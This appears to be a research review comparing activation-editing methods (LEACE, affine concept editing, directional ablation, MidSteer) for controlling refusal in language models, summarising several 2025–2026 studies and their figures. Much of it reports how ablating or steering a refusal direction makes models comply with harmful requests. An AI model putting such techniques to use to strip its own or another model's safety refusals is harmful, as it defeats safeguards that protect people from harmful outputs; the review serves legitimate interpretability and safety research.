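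The other difference is that LEACE accounts for correlations between features. *LEACE* gives an example with two features. The first is 1 or −1 at random, the concept label is independently 1 or −1, and the second feature is the sum of the two. Only the second feature is correlated with the label. Setting it to zero, as ablation would, erases the label with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead sets the second feature equal to the first, which also erases the label but with a mean squared change of 1. The first feature predicts part of the second, so LEACE can keep that part without keeping the label.

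In practice this seems to preserve much of the other information in the representations. After LEACE removed gender from a model's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Belrose and her co-authors also erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that projects towards the origin and ignores correlations. Because the older method lacks both of LEACE's refinements, we can't tell from this comparison how much each one contributes.

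### Erasing information and controlling behaviour

These results suggested that LEACE might improve on the ablation step in ACE. But when Marshall and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments, it did not improve standardization and often made it worse. They give no figures and don't describe how they combined LEACE with the rest of ACE, so it is hard to know why.

One possible reason is that LEACE only has to make the class averages equal, while standardized steering has to bring every activation to the same level. In the example with two features, the second feature originally averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other. After LEACE, it is still 1 for half of the points and −1 for the other half. These values no longer predict the label, so the erasure is complete. But a model that used the second feature to decide whether to refuse would still treat half of the prompts one way and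 half the other. ACE would give the feature the same value for every prompt. LEACE changes activations less, but the variation it preserves may interfere with standardization.

LEACE can also make activations longer, whereas an orthogonal projection such as ablation cannot. In early attempts to apply LEACE at every layer, activations in some models grew until the output was no longer a valid number. Belrose and her co-authors fixed this by mixing in some orthogonal projection whenever the total variance would otherwise grow. Runaway growth is less likely to explain the result of the refusal trial, since Marshall and colleagues edit only one layer.

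ACE erases the difference in means at any fixed α. In the worked example, both class averages move to (4, 1) at α = 0 and to (6, 1) at α = 1. By the equal-averages theorem, a linear classifier then cannot predict which group an edited activation came from. The same information is erased at both settings, but if ACE works, the model complies with everything at α = 0 and refuses everything at α = 1. Controlling the model's behaviour therefore requires choosing a level as well as a direction.

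Linear erasure may also leave information that a neural network can still use. Another post on EleutherAI's blog describes a version of LEACE for data with known labels. With equal-sized classes, it subtracts half of r from examples with the behaviour and adds half of r to those without. This makes the averages equal with an even smaller change than ordinary LEACE needs. But in preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often became better at identifying the concept than networks trained on the original data. Because the edit depends on the label, it leaves traces that neural networks can detect even though linear classifiers can't. This is less of a problem in steering, where the model's weights are already fixed and it can't learn to exploit such traces. Still, Marshall and colleagues list incomplete erasure and flaws in the steering vector as possible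 reasons why ACE's control of refusal is imperfect, and suggest studying whether nonlinear methods are necessary.

### Directional ablation as a special case of LEACE

In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved that ablation is the same edit as LEACE, and therefore the best way to erase a concept, if activations have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix. The constant term in LEACE then disappears and whitening does nothing. The covariance between the activations and a yes-or-no label is always a multiple of r, so LEACE reduces to v − proj_r(v).

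The first condition is close to assuming that the origin is a sensible default, which Marshall and colleagues object to. ACE drops that assumption but still measures position along r with an ordinary dot product. In general, this gives the smallest change only if the second condition also holds.

Gaintseva and colleagues also studied replacing one concept with another. Subtracting twice the projection, v − 2proj_r(v), turns an activation into its mirror image, and they derived a version called LEACE-Switch that accounts for the mean and covariance. Both edits also turn the target concept into the source, which is often unwanted. When LEACE-Switch was used to make an image model draw motorcycles instead of horses, the model also drew horses when asked for motorcycles. On those prompts, the score for how well the images matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 53.3. Their main method, MidSteer,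 requires only that the edited activations have the same covariance with the source concept as the original ones had with the target. It left the score at 70.7 and was about as good as LEACE-Switch at turning horses into motorcycles.

They also tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7b-chat. At the strongest setting reported, MidSteer lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and left helpfulness unchanged. Ordinary steering at the same setting raised toxicity slightly, to 0.380. It also lowered a score for preserving unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10, whereas MidSteer scored 8.48.

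Allowing for covariance helped here, although LEACE had not helped Marshall and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because Gaintseva and colleagues wanted to change one concept and preserve others, whereas Marshall and colleagues wanted the same degree of refusal on every prompt. MidSteer's result still depends on each activation's starting value.

Affine steering also predates ACE. Gaintseva and colleagues note that Singh and colleagues derived affine edits in 2024 that match the averages, and optionally the covariances, of two groups of activations. These edits move one group onto the other, whereas ACE sets every activation to the same level along r. The main experiments in *MidSteer* cover neither ACE nor refusal, so it remains to be tested whether an edit could use r⁻ as its reference point, allow for covariance, and still standardize refusal.

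## Is refusal an affine function of a model's activations?

Marshall and colleagues tested ACE on ten open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B, models from the Qwen, Yi and Gemma families, and one RNN. They took harmful requests, which chat models are supposed to refuse, from the AdvBench dataset and harmless everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They computed the averages r⁺ and r⁻ from activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the model begins its answer. They then edited the residual stream at one layer near the middle of the network, at every token position. Later layers read only the edited stream, so nothing from earlier layers could bypass the edit.

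Llama 3 70B also judged whether each answer was a refusal. Its prompt contained five worked examples, followed by a request and the model's answer. In one example, labelled as not a refusal, a chatbot explains that it has no favourite food because it can't eat.

If steering were perfectly standardized, harmful and harmless requests would have the same curve of refusal rate against α. In Llama 3 8B, ACE brought the two curves closer together than CAA. With ACE at α = 1, the model refused even to list things to consider when changing careers. But the curves nearly met only when α was slightly below 0 or slightly above 1, and at exactly 0 and 1 the model's response still depended partly on the request. ACE was also more standardized than CAA on the other models, although on some of them no method fully controlled refusal.

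The most striking result came from the RNN, a chat version of RWKV-v5. When Marshall and colleagues ablated the refusal direction and gave the model a harmful request, it produced a string of digits and word fragments. With ACE at α = 0, it wrote ordinary sentences. The activations showed that ablation was a far stronger edit in this model than in Llama 2, which would be expected if RWKV's compliant average lies far from the origin along r. However, the paper contains only one example of the difference, and one can't tell from a single RNN whether recurrence contributed to it.

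The experiments have other limits. The researchers chose each layer by looking at the steered answers, and a poor choice either had no effect or produced nonsense, so the results show what ACE can do at a good layer. They don't state how many layers they edited when they ablated RWKV. If they edited all of them, as Arditi's group did, some of the damage may have come from the number of edits. They asked the judge only about refusal, so it might well count meaningless text as compliance. Refusal was the only behaviour they tested.

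The paper's title also runs together three claims that could be true or false separately:

- The zero point is not the origin. Refusal is absent at some other level along r.
- One direction is enough. An activation's position along r determines whether the model refuses.
- The relation is not curved. Moving further along r always means more refusal, at a constant rate.

The comparison between ACE and ablation bears mainly on the zero point, because both methods use a single direction and assume a straight relation.

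### Is the zero point away from the origin?

Vincent Siu, whom Marshall and colleagues thank for feedback on their paper, has since led two studies that compare ACE with ablation. In the earlier one, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, replaced the choice of layer by eye with an automatic procedure. It scores each candidate direction by

cos(a₊, b) + cos(a, b₋)

In this formula, a is the average activation on harmless prompts and b is the average on harmful ones. A plus sign marks an average taken after an edit that adds refusal, and a minus sign marks one taken after an edit that removes it. The score is high if adding refusal makes the activations on harmless prompts resemble those on harmful ones, and removing it does the reverse. The procedure does not use the model's answers. For ACE on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, the procedure selected different layers from those Marshall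 and colleagues had chosen.

With this procedure, neither edit was best on every model. Gemma-2-9B complied with 78% of harmful requests after ACE and about 47% after ablation, while Qwen2.5-72B complied with 57% after ACE and about 88% after ablation. Siu and colleagues suggest that some models may represent refusal linearly and others affinely.

But if Qwen's zero point were the origin, ACE and ablation at the same layer would be nearly the same edit, so a linear representation can't explain a gap of about 30 percentage points between them. The gap is probably there because Siu and colleagues applied ablation at every layer and ACE at only one, so later layers could restore refusal after ACE. Ablation may also push activations past the compliant average, which could help for the same reason that ACE worked better slightly below zero. The Gemma result is stronger evidence for a zero point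 away from the origin, because ACE outperformed ablation there with fewer edits. However, ablation may have done worse only because repeating it damaged Gemma's answers.

The later study measured side effects as well. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five steering methods on three models. If y is a test score before steering and y′ the score after it, their two measures are

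effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) on the target behaviour

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²) on all the other behaviours

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves. For refusal, "improvement" means complying with more harmful requests, since the researchers were testing how easily steering can remove refusal. The ratios below are effectiveness divided by entanglement, and higher is better.

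| Target | Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | ACE | 5.96 | 7.91 | 9.68 |
| Refusal | Ablation | no value | 6.70 | 4.62 |
| Bias | ACE | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
| Bias | Ablation | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |

The refusal value for ablation on Gemma is missing because Siu and colleagues rejected any edit that changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much, which ruled out every ablation they tried on that model. On the other two models, ablation removed more refusal than ACE. On the prompts used to choose the layer, it scored 0.80 to ACE's 0.65 on Llama and 0.78 to 0.61 on Qwen. ACE has better ratios because it had smaller side effects.

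A better zero point should produce smaller side effects, since ACE at α = 0 barely changes the activations on a typical harmless prompt. But in this study too, ablation edited every layer and ACE only one, which could by itself explain the smaller side effects. The ranking also varies by task and model size. Ablation did better on bias in all three models, although no method achieved 20% of the possible improvement. For refusal in smaller Qwen models, ablation did better at 1.5 billion parameters (4.69 to 3.96) and ACE did better at 3 billion (8.54 to 7.63). Dang and Ngo (2026) found in *Centered Ablation* that on some models ACE's offset disturbs more answers to harmless requests than their own correction does.

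There is therefore good evidence that the origin is a poor zero point in some models, but weaker evidence that the compliant average is the right one in all of them. Applying ACE and ablation at the same layers would be a fairer test. *SteeringSafety* also used ACE only to remove refusal, so it didn't test whether α = 1 makes a model refuse everything.

### Is one direction enough?

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used difference in means to compute a separate refusal direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets asked for help with crime or for hate speech. Others asked for things the model cannot do, assumed that it has a body, or left out information needed for an answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where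 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

Yet adding almost any of the directions had the same effect. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model normally refused half of the test prompts. In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, the steered model refused at least 85% of each of the harmful and harmless sets of prompts. Both exceptions used the direction for incomplete questions. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced. The one from questions that assume the model has a body made the model stress that it isn't human, and the one from incomplete questions made it express confusion.

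This test is less demanding than it looks, because Joad and colleagues chose strengths that produced a high refusal rate, where all effective directions will look alike. They report a similar trade-off at lower strengths, though the directions from non-safety refusals took effect more gradually. Using sparse autoencoders, they found a small core of features active across all the kinds of refusal, alongside many features specific to one or a few kinds. Adding any of the directions may increase the activity of the shared core, which could explain why their effects are similar.

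Removing refusal was harder. When Joad and colleagues ablated a safety direction, refusals on safety prompts collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of non-safety prompts. The collapse on safety prompts is hard to reconcile with another of their results. On a pool of prompts that the models normally refused, ablating the main safety direction removed only 2–14% of refusals, depending on the model. Ablating a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets removed 70–87%. So one direction can remove most refusals if it comes from varied examples, but a direction from one kind of refusal may not work on the others. Marshall and colleagues used only harmful requests as their examples of refusal, so their α = 0 may mean "no safety refusal", and a model at that setting might still decline a question it can't understand.

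Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are needed. They extracted up to five directions and stacked them as the rows of a matrix V. To induce refusal they added a weighted sum of the rows to the activation, and to suppress it they removed everything in the space the rows span:

h′ = h + Vᵀα

h′ = (I − P)h

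Here α is a list of weights, one per direction, and P projects onto that space. With one direction, the second formula is ordinary ablation. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent and showed the intended change. In the paper's terms, refusal has a steering dimensionality of one if one direction is enough both to induce and to suppress it, and further directions add little.

By this standard, safety refusal was one-dimensional in both models they tested, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, which supports Marshall and colleagues' use of a single direction. Different extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well, so r is probably not the only possible one.

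When a prompt told the model to refuse everything, however, it declined even to compare nuclear fission with fusion, and the safety direction did little to stop these refusals. Directions extracted from examples of general refusal also did little to stop them, even when five were used at once. Ablating these directions was ineffective in Llama and made Qwen's text incoherent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry, but their experiment allows other explanations. They extracted the safety directions at the end of the prompt and the general ones at the end of a finished answer, so the general directions may describe what a written refusal looks like rather than how the model decides to refuse. A model told to refuse may also be using its general ability to follow instructions, which a refusal direction probably wouldn't control. And because their ablation moves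 activations towards the origin, Qwen's incoherence resembles the failure that Marshall and colleagues found in RWKV. Restoring the compliant average in all five directions might prevent the incoherence, but Wang and colleagues did not try this.

It is also unclear how much r measures refusal and how much it measures harm, because the usual examples differ in both. An experiment in *COSMIC* partly separates the two. Siu and colleagues told models to refuse every prompt, then computed the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts as usual. Both groups now contained only refusals, so a direction that measured only outward refusal should have vanished. But in Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the new direction removed refusal on 22 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than ablating the normal one. In Qwen2.5-72B, it removed refusal on about 72 points fewer. Siu and colleagues take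 the successes as evidence that a hidden distinction between refusing and complying survives the instruction. The Llama result could also be explained by the direction representing harmfulness, which in turn affects whether the model refuses.

### Is the relation curved?

The refusal rate can't be an affine function of anything that varies without limit, because it has to stay between 0% and 100%. The title's claim is about how strongly an activation represents refusal, so it is compatible with a refusal rate that levels off at both ends. A rate that rises and then falls as α increases would be a more serious problem for the claim.

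Siu and colleagues found such reversals in *COSMIC* when they used ACE to restore refusal in five weakly aligned models, which readily comply with harmful requests. They had made three of these by removing refusal with ACE, and the other two were community versions of Llama 3.1 trained not to refuse. At α = 1, compliance with harmful requests fell by 10–20%, and the models refused few additional harmless requests. Higher values did not reliably reduce harmful compliance further. The altered Gemma-2-9B complied with more harmful requests at α = 2 and α = 3 than before steering. In one of the community models, α = 2 undid the improvement from α = 1.

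Siu and colleagues suggest that refusal may not be a simple linear or affine function in these models, or that the difference in means may not capture the right direction. The second explanation seems quite plausible. In a model that rarely refuses, the average activation on harmful prompts comes mostly from prompts it answers, so r⁺ is a poor estimate of its activations during refusal. A third possible explanation is that activations at α = 3 are far outside the usual range, so later layers may respond unpredictably even if the relation is affine between 0 and 1.

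Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues argue more directly in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (2025) that refusal is nonlinear. They recorded the activations of six small models on harmful and harmless prompts and compressed them with three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps the directions in which the data vary most, while t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear and are designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then scored how well the harmful and harmless prompts separated, from 0 for complete overlap to −1 for very strong separation. At the best layer of each model, PCA scored between −0.40 and −0.51, t-SNE between −0.60 and −0.73, and UMAP between −0.65 and −0.89.

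These scores don't show that the boundary between the groups is curved. A straight line can perfectly separate two long parallel bands of points, yet the first principal component would run along the bands and mix the groups. Unlike the difference in means, PCA ignores the labels, so a poor PCA score is little evidence of how well r would do. Hildebrandt and colleagues also compared prompts rather than refusals and did no steering. More usefully, they observed that harmful prompts sometimes formed several smaller clusters, which fits Joad and colleagues' finding that different kinds of refusal have different directions.

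The best evidence for a steady relation comes from ordinary chat models. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma and Llama with directions built from sparse autoencoder features, refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts rose steadily with the strength of the edit. Random features had much weaker effects that did not rise steadily. The experiment used addition rather than ACE, and a steady rise doesn't prove that the underlying relation is affine. But the result suggests that the reversals in *COSMIC* have more to do with weakened refusal training or extreme values of α than with how chat models normally represent refusal.
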